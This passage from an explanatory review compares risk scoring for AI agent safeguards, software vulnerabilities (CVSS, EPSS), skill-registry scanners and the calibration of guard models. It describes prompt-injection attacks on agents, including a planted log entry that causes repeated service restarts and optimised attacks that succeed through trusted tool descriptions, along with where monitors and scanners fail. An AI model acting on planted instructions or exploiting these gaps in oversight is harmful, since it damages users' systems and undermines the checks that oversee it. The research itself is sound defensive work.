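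A tree doesn't help a team choose between two flaws that both lead to Act. CISA's version also has no "unknown" answer, so analysts who lack evidence must make the most reasonable assumption. Spring and colleagues called their trees hypotheses that needed testing before anyone relied on them.

### Separate limits for one task

An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

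RATION is a system that sets limits for each task before the agent starts work. A language model reads the user's request and extracts any explicit limits, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and three thresholds based on past runs:

- the total number of tool calls
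- the number of calls that change data or contact a third party
- the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes

Du and colleagues normally set each threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs, so about 5% of those runs went above it. While the agent works, ordinary code checks every call without consulting a language model. RATION blocks any call that would break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list. If the agent passes one of the three thresholds, RATION pauses the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half. For example, a threshold of 10 data-changing calls would rise to 15, then to 22.5.

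RATION keeps a separate running total for each quantity. If it added them together, an agent that used very few tokens could make many more changes to data before reaching the limit.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. On the hardest, DTap, attackers achieved their goal in 38.7% of runs without a defence and 16.5% with RATION. The agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack with RATION, 69.1% compared with 65.7%. On the other three benchmarks, attackers succeeded in at most 1.4% of runs.

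Du and colleagues switched on the controls one group at a time, measured how often attacks succeeded, and found that most of the improvement came from the fixed rules.

| Controls in use | DTap telecom tasks | AgentDyn benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus the three thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

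The thresholds made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%, with a margin of error of about four points. These results are better evidence for fixed rules than for tracking several risk measures.

The rules also had a gap, because RATION treated tool descriptions as trusted. When Du and colleagues used automated methods to optimise attacks against RATION, success rates on the telecom tasks rose to between 12% and 16%, and most of the successful attacks worked through those descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

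### One budget for many steps

Pan and colleagues also follow an agent through a whole task, but they keep a single number. Their system gives each task a risk budget of 20. Before each step, it samples 200 possible outcomes, scores how bad each would be, and averages roughly the worst 5% of the scores, with slightly more weight on the very worst. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and looks for another. After repeated failures, such as three retries, it ends the task with a safe reply. Otherwise the agent takes the step, and the system deducts the step's score from the budget.

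Suppose 189 of the 200 outcomes cost 0.4 each and the other 11 cost 30 each. The ordinary average is about 2, well within the budget, but the average of the worst outcomes is 30, so the system rejects the step.

In one test with GPT-4o, attackers who put malicious instructions directly into the prompt succeeded 40.35% of the time against the full system, which averages the worst outcomes. When Pan and colleagues used an ordinary average instead, the rate rose to 71.75%. Supporters of a single score can take this as evidence that a well-designed number can deal with unlikely disasters.

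The system can't deal with very unlikely outcomes, though. A sample of 200 outcomes has only about a 0.2% chance of including a one-in-100,000 disaster, so it would almost always miss the $1 million loss in the earlier example. The system also needs 2.34 times as much computing as an undefended agent, mainly because of the sampling.

The shared budget also mixes different kinds of risk. The rule-based part of the cost formula assigns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to a low-risk read and 6 × 1.8 = 10.8 to a high-risk network action. Reading 27 harmless files uses as much of the budget as one high-risk network action, so a long research task could leave too little for the message that delivers the results.

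On AgentDojo, another benchmark of planted instructions, Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.68% and a false negative rate of 3.93% with GPT-4o. The first figure is most likely the share of tasks that the agent failed for any reason, although they define it as the share of harmless cases that the system flags. It equals 100% minus the share of tasks that the agent completed, 63.32%. They also report a "false positive rate" of 43.26% for an agent with no defence, which has no means of flagging anything.

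The false negative rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, which was 47.51% without a defence. The system therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the agent completed 63.32% of its tasks, up from 56.74% undefended. These figures don't measure how many harmless steps the system blocked.

### Fixed rules first, then a score

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends combining fixed rules with a score. The rules would determine what an agent may never do, and the score would determine only how much scrutiny its other actions get. For example, a company might forbid its agents to send personal data to outsiders without explicit approval, however low the score. For actions the rules allow, the score would determine whether the agent needs extra approval or the company keeps a fuller log.

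The review also suggests matching checks to the level of risk. Low-risk reads go ahead with narrow permissions and a log entry. For medium-risk operations, the server that holds the data checks both the agent's authority and the user's. For payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions, the user has to approve the action again.

A fixed rule is attractive because nobody has to work out whether the chance of a disaster is 0.0005 or 0.002. But a ban, which is the threshold rule with the threshold set at zero, still involves a judgement about costs. If a needless block costs $5, and a ban stops 10,000 harmless transfers for every leak it prevents, the ban is worthwhile only if a leak costs more than $50,000. The company makes that judgement once, in advance, and anyone can examine it.

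A rule also has to depend on something software can check. Code can easily tell whether an email is going to the address the user named. A ban on sending personal data is harder to apply because the software first has to recognise personal data, which may require a classifier with its own threshold and errors. Even RATION's explicit limits depend on a language model reading the request correctly.

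*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a looser version of the mixed position. Its guard, SkillSonar, is itself a skill and contains instructions for the agent to rate each action it proposes at one of four risk levels. Each level has its own response.

| Level | Kind of action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Routine, clearly needed for the task, no meaningful side effects | Allow |
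| R1 | Probably harmless, such as a small edit within the task | Narrow the action or state its intended scope, then proceed |
| R2 | Material risk, such as changing many files or using sensitive data | Justify it and reduce its scope where possible; ask the user if it affects sensitive data, lasting changes or external accounts |
| R3 | Clearly outside the task or malicious, such as secretly sending data out | Block it or find a safer way to do the task |

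Every level is defined by what the agent should do next, which makes the scale easier to use than one that runs from 0 to 10. But at R2, the agent also has to consider what the action affects before it knows whether to ask the user.

Yang and colleagues tested the guard against malicious skills. For the types of attack they had used to develop it, the attack success rate with the language model GLM-5 fell from 48.2% to 10.4%, while the average score for completing the user's task fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 1.9%, but the task score fell from 0.73 to 0.53.

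The same experiments show that the choice of rules matters a lot. A built-in Claude Code setting that asks for confirmation before edits and tool calls reduced the attack success rate on GLM-5 to 12.2%, but the task score fell to 0.65. When Yang and colleagues exempted seven common commands from confirmation, including the one that runs Python programs, the task score recovered completely, but the attack success rate rose back to 46.0%, almost as high as with no guard.

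No separate program enforces SkillSonar's ban on R3 actions, so it isn't really a fixed rule. The agent reads the guard's instructions, judges the level of its own action and may fail to follow the prescribed response. In the main tests, Yang and colleagues told the agent to consult the guard before doing anything else. When they installed the guard without that instruction, attacks of the familiar types succeeded 40.0% of the time.

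## What vulnerability scores have and have not predicted

Software flaws are a good test of whether risk scores agree with one another and predict harm. Security teams have scored flaws with CVSS since 2005, and CISA publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV), a dated list of flaws that attackers have used. Researchers can look up the score a flaw had soon after it became public, then check whether CISA later added the flaw to the catalog.

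### How CVSS calculates severity

Version 3.1 of CVSS starts with a person answering eight questions about a flaw. Seven of the answers have these numerical values.

| Question | Values |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? (AV) | Anywhere on the network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, on the machine itself 0.55, physically present 0.2 |
| How complex is the attack? (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| What access must the attacker already have? (PR) | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
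| Must another person do something? (UI) | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| How much confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) is lost? (three questions) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth question, called scope, asks whether an attack can do damage beyond the part of the system that the flawed software controls. When it can't, the calculation is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
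- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

When an attack can spread further, the formula uses different constants and a term raised to the 15th power.

The worst answers to the first seven questions describe a flaw that anyone can easily attack over the internet, without an account or anyone's help, and that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. They add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, or "critical". This was also the most common set of answers, given for 9,979 of the 73,446 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had scored with version 3.1 as of January 2021 (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System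 Base Score Equation*).

If the attack is just as easy but only leaks data, impact falls to 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the score is 7.5. An attack that only crashes the system also scores 7.5, because confidentiality and availability count equally in the formula. A hospital can restart a crashed booking system, but it can't take back leaked patient records. For a company that controls machinery, the crash could easily be worse than the leak.

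The formula also adds impact to ease of attack, whereas an expected loss multiplies the damage by its probability. If the damage is total, a flaw scores 6.0 even when exploiting it requires administrator privileges, physical access to the machine, careful preparation and another person's help.

Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced this formula with a table. The table sorts flaws into 270 groups, scores each group based on experts' comparisons, and adjusts scores slightly within each group. Version 4.0 also drops the scope question and rates damage to other connected systems separately. The pure leak and the pure crash still get the same score, now 8.7.

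FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, says the score measures severity and that people should not use it to measure risk. But *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) found that 59% of the 196 CVSS users surveyed used the score to decide which flaws to deal with first, and 56% used it in risk assessments. FIRST provides optional scores that adjust for current threats and for the user's own systems, but only 55% of those surveyed used them at work.

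### The same flaw, rated twice

Wunder and colleagues asked each participant to answer the CVSS questions from short descriptions of four security problems. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses", and participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw the researchers analysed.

Participants also disagreed about where the attacker could be. One flaw let an attacker take over a computer when someone opened a malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat. About 60% called this an attack on the machine itself, which matches the official guidance. But 40% called it a network attack, since the file usually arrives by email. If the other answers describe a full takeover that requires the victim to open the file, the first choice gives a score of 7.8 and the second gives 8.8.

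Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity level. That figure counts people rather than ratings, so it makes individual ratings look less stable than they were. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed, which is still a high rate for a scale with only five levels, from "none" to "critical".

The researchers chose problems that experts found hard to rate, so ratings of ordinary flaws would probably change less often. Two of the four problems in the repeat survey also consisted of a missing precaution, which causes no harm by itself and which CVSS isn't really designed to rate. Leaving those two out hardly affects the result, because 25 of the remaining 59 ratings (42%) changed.

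Participants' years of work with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often they gave the answers in the official guidance. Those who said they consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it.

The inconsistency comes from the answers, not from the arithmetic, since two people who give the same eight answers always get the same score. A scanner that asks a language model to rate a skill on several factors has the same weakness.

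### Testing the formula against its makers

Critics have also called the formula arbitrary. FIRST doesn't explain why an attack from a nearby network should be worth 0.62, or why the formula includes a 15th power. According to Mell and colleagues, members of the group that maintains CVSS labelled a set of real flaws by severity in 2014 and 2015, then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would reproduce those labels as closely as possible.

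To test the result, Mell and colleagues asked 12 members of the group to compare 66 sets of answers, two at a time, and say which was more severe. These sets covered 90% of the flaws that NVD had scored. They told the members to use their own judgement and ignore existing scores. They then combined the 12 rankings by a voting method and searched for scores that fitted the combined ranking while staying as close as possible to CVSS. These scores differed from CVSS by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one set of answers was in the wrong CVSS band. Its score was 6.8 ("medium"), but the experts' ranking made it "high".

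This is good but narrow evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary. The test compares the formula with the opinions of 12 experts who already knew it well and were all co-authors of the study. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs and put 14.4% in opposite orders. Voting smoothed out these differences. The experts also started from completed answers, so the test skipped the step where Wunder's participants had so much trouble. It didn't cover attacks or losses.

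Mell and colleagues agree with critics that most of the arithmetic is invalid, because nothing shows that the gap between "low" and "high" has a particular size. They defend the scores only as a way to rank flaws. Even this favourable study doesn't support multiplying a CVSS score by a probability to get an expected loss.

The study also corrects a common misreading of the "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points in the CVSS specification. The term means the furthest that any test score fell outside the band its raters had chosen, which Mell and colleagues, with Spring as second author, measured at 0.2 points. Spring and colleagues appear to have treated the 0.5 as a margin of error around every score when they argued for SSVC.

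### Four systems, 600 flaws

FIRST also publishes EPSS, the daily estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. Its model uses factors such as the flaw's age, the software's maker, online discussion and whether attack code is available. CVSS and EPSS measure different things, so there is no reason to expect their scores to match.

In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index is a research model that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and its product's history. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 of all four systems.

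To measure agreement, they divided the scores into ten bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. Kappa for CVSS and EPSS was 0.00, partly because the bands had equal widths. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 went into the eighth band, while one with an EPSS score of 0.05 went into the first, even if 0.05 made it one of the flaws most likely to be attacked. Measures that compare only the order of the flaws probably give a fairer description, and they found a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS.

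Ties were a more practical problem. A list of the top 20 flaws by CVSS had to include 198 flaws because so many tied with the 20th. The top three CVSS bands contained more than half of all 600 flaws. EPSS had the opposite problem, with only four flaws in its top three occupied bands.

### Forecasting a rare event

Koscinski and colleagues tested EPSS on all 1,226 flaws in KEV at the time. They looked up each flaw's score at the start of every month before it entered the catalog and took the highest. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. They concluded that EPSS underperforms as a predictive tool.

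A forecast of a rare event can be excellent without ever going above 0.5, so this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model gives 100 flaws a 10% chance of attack and another 9,900 flaws a 0.1% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Attackers would be expected to exploit about 10 flaws in each group. No flaw has a score above 0.1, but a team that fixed only the first 100, or 1% of the flaws, would prevent about half of the attacks.

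The test also included only flaws that attackers had exploited. Checking whether EPSS is calibrated requires taking all the flaws that scored about 0.1, including those that attackers didn't exploit, and seeing whether about 10% were exploited within 30 days. The favourable result for CVSS has the same problem. Of the 13 flaws in the Microsoft sample that were in KEV, 12 had a CVSS score of at least 7, but so did a large share of the other flaws in the sample.

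The criticism is partly right. A team that waited for a score of 0.5 before acting would have missed about four-fifths of the flaws that later entered KEV. This is a good reason not to use 0.5 as a threshold when a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary repair.

The missed four-fifths includes the flaws that had no EPSS score before they entered the catalog, which made up 22.4% of the total. Attackers sometimes use a flaw before anyone publishes it, and no public score can help in those cases. These results all come from older versions of EPSS, because the scores stop in December 2024 and version 4 began in March 2025.

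### Forty exploited flaws and 1,919 places

A better test uses each scoring system to fill a repair list of the same length, then counts how many of the listed flaws attackers later exploit. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran this test in *Ties at the Top* on two groups of flaws, one published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and the other in the first three months of 2026.

For each flaw, they reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores available 30 days after publication. They removed flaws already in KEV and made a separate list of the top 5% by each score. Then they counted how many flaws on each list entered KEV during the next 180 days.

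| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws considered | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on how ties are broken | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Expected on a random list | 2 | 0.6 |

In 2025, EPSS was clearly better at this task. Even with every tie broken in its favor, the CVSS list would have included only 9 of the 40. But the CVSS list was better than a random one, and the highest scores were quite informative. Of the 241 flaws that scored above 9.8, three (1.2%) later entered KEV, compared with 0.1% of all the flaws considered.

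The early 2026 result doesn't show which system is better. With only 11 later KEV entries, one flaw more or less would have removed the difference, and breaking the CVSS ties differently could have put EPSS ahead.

In both periods, most places on the CVSS list went to flaws tied at 9.8. In 2025, 241 flaws scored higher, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 flaws at 9.8. In early 2026, there were 589 places for 1,434 flaws at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by publication date, earliest first, so the last place in early 2026 went to a flaw published on 11 February, and a flaw published in March with a score of 9.8 could not get on the list. The company would have believed it was choosing repairs by severity, but publication date would have determined most of them.

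EPSS had hardly any ties because it doesn't round its scores to one decimal place. Seven flaws were tied at the cut-off in 2025 and five in early 2026, and none of them later entered KEV.

The results also depended on the length of the list. When the list held 10% of the 2025 flaws, EPSS included 20 of the 40 and CVSS included 9. When it held only 1%, EPSS included 8 and CVSS included 5, though breaking ties differently could have raised the CVSS figure to 9.

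Adding the CVSS list to the EPSS list was about as useful as making the EPSS list longer, even though the two lists had only 268 flaws in common in 2025. The combined list had 3,570 flaws and included 19 of the 40 later KEV entries. An EPSS list of 3,837 flaws included 20 of them.

The results also depended on who supplied the CVSS score. NVD publishes its own scores alongside those from software makers and other organisations, and about 60% of the flaws in each period had only these outside scores to go on. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored the outside scores, the number of later KEV entries on the CVSS list fell from 5 to 1 for 2025 and from 4 to 0 for early 2026. CVSS rankings will depend even more on outside scores from now on, because NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, said in April 2026 that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation that registered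 a flaw had supplied one.

One flaw's scores changed considerably in the weeks after it was published on 19 December 2025. After seven days, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside organisation and an EPSS score of 0.035, which put it on both lists. That EPSS score was already in the top 5%, though it would have looked negligible to anyone waiting for 0.5. After 30 days, the EPSS score had risen to 0.638, but the flaw had dropped off the CVSS list because the method now used NVD's own score of 8.8. The flaw entered KEV on 11 March 2026.

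KEV is an imperfect record of attacks. It gives the date CISA listed a flaw, not the date attackers first used it, and attackers may have exploited flaws it doesn't list. EPSS forecasts attacks within 30 days, while this test counted KEV entries over 180 days. The test therefore shows how well EPSS ranks flaws, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

CVSS may still measure severity well despite a poor result here, since a flaw can deserve a 9.8 even if nobody ever attacks it. But a company can't calculate an expected loss by combining CVSS with EPSS. EPSS provides a probability, but a CVSS score isn't an amount of money and doesn't reflect what the company keeps on the affected machine.

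Both groups of flaws had scores from EPSS version 4. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which develops the model, reports that version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data from May 2026. This measure rewards a model for ranking exploited flaws above others, and a random guess scores about 0.025 while a perfect model scores 1. The company says that it also improved calibration, but gives no figures.

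### Three scanners on ClawHub

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners for agent skills. It covered 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, on 31 May 2026. The authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

- **VirusTotal** runs a skill's files through about 70 antivirus programs and checks its links against lists of dangerous sites.
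- **Static analysis** searches the text and code for suspicious patterns, such as commands that download and run a program.
- **SkillSpector**, NVIDIA's scanner, uses rules and a language model to judge what the instructions would let an agent do, and whether the skill is open about it.

In the registry, 35,600 skills (53%) had a flag from at least one of the three scanners. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had a flag from all three.

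The 81.9% is mostly a result of how many skills SkillSpector flags, so it is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, while VirusTotal flagged 5,225 and static analysis 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the other two did, it would still have been the only one to flag at least 70% of the flagged skills.

Comparing the scanners in pairs is more useful. VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, and both flagged the same 586. If each had flagged its skills at random, they would have agreed on about 343, so their agreement is better than chance but weak. *Context Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Skills.sh directory, where five scanners flagged 8,402 skills between them. Of these, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and only 33 had a flag from all five.

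Different definitions of a flag also make scanners look less consistent. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) lists the rules for three scanners that ClawHub uses. A skill counts as flagged by one scanner if the verdict is "malicious", by SkillSpector if it recommends against installing the skill, and by Tencent's scanner if the score is 60 or less. Koc and colleagues used a broader rule and counted every skill that a scanner labelled suspicious or malicious.

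### Did the scanners make mistakes?

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. The researchers compared the scanners' flags with the registry's final verdict on each skill.

| Registry's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | By static analysis | By SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
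| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but hardly any of the malicious ones, fewer even than the clean ones in proportion. Its score would therefore be misleading as a general measure of danger. Koc and colleagues think it missed the malicious skills because the evidence against them was mainly in their bundled code or their origin, which SkillSpector doesn't fully examine.

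A high score can also be correct without meaning that anything is wrong. One skill uses the user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it 100, but the registry rated it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. The score reflects how much access the user is granting, and whether that access is acceptable depends on what the user wants.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model that had been given the scanners' results produced almost all of the verdicts. A model that followed VirusTotal on malware and SkillSpector on everything else would produce much the same pattern, even if both scanners were often wrong.

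Human judgement gives a more independent check. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) started with 276 ClawHub skills whose files they could match exactly to the scanned version. The scanners were VirusTotal, static analysis and one that used a language model. Two annotators with software security experience judged 180 of the skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, such as a risk to privacy or money. The rates below are estimates for all 276 skills.

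| Scanner | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 39% | 19% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 78% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 75% | 15% | 51% |

Of the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% should have been flagged. The scanners' different aims can't explain all of these results, because if the scanners together cover the main risks, at least one of them should flag any skill that needs review.

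Using all three scanners helped surprisingly little. These rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills should have been flagged. The language-model scanner alone found about 65 of them. Adding the other two raised the total to only about 70 and produced about 20 more false alarms. Scanners that complemented one another well should have raised the total much more.

But this test is unfair to VirusTotal, because antivirus programs scan for malware and cannot tell when a skill requests more access than it needs. If malicious skills were as common in the sample as in the registry's own verdicts, only about one of the 276 would be malicious. The sample is therefore almost useless for judging how well VirusTotal finds malware. The annotators could also have missed something that an antivirus program recognised.

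The scanners were most likely measuring different things and also making many mistakes. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show each scanner's results separately, with its version and what it examined. This would help with the differences in what scanners measure. To address the mistakes, registries would need to test their scanners regularly against human judgements, ideally with many more skills and a deliberate search for malicious ones.

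### From software flaws to agent instructions

Some of these lessons apply directly to agents. A score with few distinct values will give many tool calls the same rating, as it does with flaws, so a company with limited review time should decide in advance which to review first. It should also record which person, company or model supplied each rating. If harm is rare, an action with a score of 0.03 may belong near the top of the review list.

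The EPSS results are harder to apply to AI agents. The same flaw can exist on millions of machines, so an attack on one company is useful evidence about the danger to others. A popular skill is similar, but a tool call often combines a command, a set of files and a user's request that may never occur together again. A model would then have to learn from similar actions rather than identical ones.

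Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from 30 days after publication, by which time attack code and news reports may have appeared. But a program that checks tool calls has to decide within seconds, before any evidence about the result exists.

The biggest difference is that agent instructions have no public equivalent of KEV. No public record connects harm to the prompt, skill or tool call that caused it, so the ClawHub studies had to use a language model's verdicts or human opinions. These can show whether scanners agree with a reviewer, but not whether the flagged skills harmed anyone.

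A company could build its own record by saving each action's score before the action runs and noting any harm it later traces to that action. If harm were as rare as KEV entries were among the 2025 flaws, the company would need to record about 38,000 actions to see 40 cases of harm. It would also have to let some high-scoring actions run, perhaps in an isolated copy of its systems, because it can't tell whether the score was right for an action it blocks.

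## Whether a safety classifier's score can be read as a probability

The threshold rule needs a probability of harm, and a guard model's score looks like one because it runs from 0 to 1. No public record links prompts to the harm they caused, so researchers instead take texts that annotators have labeled safe or unsafe and check, for example, whether about 90% of the texts scored 0.9 are labeled unsafe.

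### Where the number comes from

A guard model is a language model, so it gives its verdict by predicting the next word. It first assigns each possible word a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes a word more likely to come next. To get a score, developers usually take the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", ignore every other word, and calculate

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

where u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". Only the difference between them matters. Logits of 5 and 2 give a score of 0.95, and so do logits of 13 and 10.

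Training rewards a guard model for giving a high probability to the label the annotators chose. This can produce reasonable probabilities for texts like the training data, but doesn't guarantee them for other texts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guard models on prompts with almost no content. For a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, but one version of Aegis-Guard gave it 29.4%, which would mean that a blank prompt is probably unsafe. Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% for the space but 18.2% for the single word "unsafe", even though that word alone is not a dangerous request.

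### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers first note the guard's confidence in each verdict, which is the probability it gave to the label it chose. A text with a score of 0.2 gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.8. They then sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct:

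calibration error = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of verdicts in the bin and N is the total. Suppose a guard judges 100 texts, and its verdicts fall into two bins.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. This guard is overconfident because its confidence is higher than its accuracy in both bins.

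A low calibration error doesn't make a guard useful. If half the texts in a test are unsafe, a guard that calls every text unsafe with a confidence of 0.5 has an error of zero. Hu (2026) found a less extreme case in *Safety-Flag*, which tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful texts. Gemma-2-9B had an error of 0.168 and missed only 7.5%.

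The overall calibration error can also hide poor calibration on one kind of text. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most texts of both kinds as harmful.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by the same number, T, before calculating the score. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With logits of 5 and 2, for example, a T of 2 reduces the difference from 3 to 1.5 and the score from 0.95 to 0.82. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled texts, using a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

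Temperature scaling never changes the order of the texts or moves a score across 0.5, so it can't fix a guard that gives attacks lower scores than harmless prompts. It changes how many texts score above any other threshold, so a company that blocks above 0.9 would need to choose its threshold again.

Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the study were overconfident, and that choosing one temperature for each model reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu chose the temperatures using half of the texts and tested them on the other half, and both halves came from the same seven benchmarks.

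In a harder test, Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature using XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and then applied it to other benchmarks. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, or from 16.0% to 15.6% with XSTest excluded. A company therefore can't expect a temperature that someone else chose using different text to reduce error much.

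### Nine guard models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that the models tended to be overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for chatbots' responses, at 11.4%.

The errors behind these averages varied widely. WildGuard's error on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, depending on the benchmark. Its error on chatbots' responses to jailbreak attempts was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala. A developer could therefore make the guard's scores less reliable just by switching chatbots.

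When Liu and colleagues tested the guards on jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of unsafe texts that the guard catches, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. So WildGuard was very good at choosing the right label, but its confidence was a poor guide to how often it was right.

Most of this calibration error must come from underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard's verdicts were correct more often than its confidence implied. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of the labels can be wrong, so overconfidence can add at most about 13 percentage points to the error, and underconfidence must account for the other 21 or more. Underconfidence is a different fault from the one Liu and colleagues found elsewhere, but it can also be dangerous. A company that blocked only prompts scored above 0.9 might let through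 many jailbreaks that WildGuard had correctly labelled unsafe.

### Better-calibrated guards

Researchers have since built guards with calibration in mind. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe one, LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. It hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely those words would be if the text were unsafe and if it were safe, rather than predicting a verdict directly. The score depends on which assumption makes the hidden words more likely.

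Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the guard's output depend on the whole text. In one of their examples, other guards' scores rose sharply as soon as the phrase "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could change the verdict.

LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.0875 on seven benchmarks, the lowest of the 13 guards compared. The table also gives two measures of classification, averaged over six of the benchmarks. One is a ranking measure that, like AUC, is higher when a guard scores unsafe texts above safe ones.

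| Guard | Calibration error | F1 | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 78.1% | 87.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 82.8% | 94.1% |

Qwen3Guard was the best of these four at ranking texts but had the worst calibration. It is probably a better choice than LLaDA-Guard for a company that only needs to decide which texts to review first, but not for one that needs probabilities. Even LLaDA-Guard's calibration error ranged from 1.9% to 16.0% across benchmarks.

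Calibration errors are best compared within a single study, because differences in set-up evidently affect them a great deal. WildGuard's error was 14.4% in the 2024 study, but Lek and colleagues measured an average of 10.9% for the same guard. Even on the same benchmark, OpenAI's moderation dataset, its error was 33.8% in one study and 20.6% in the other. The lowest errors in the two studies, 14.4% in 2024 and 8.8% in 2026, therefore don't show that calibration improved.

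### Guards that reason before answering

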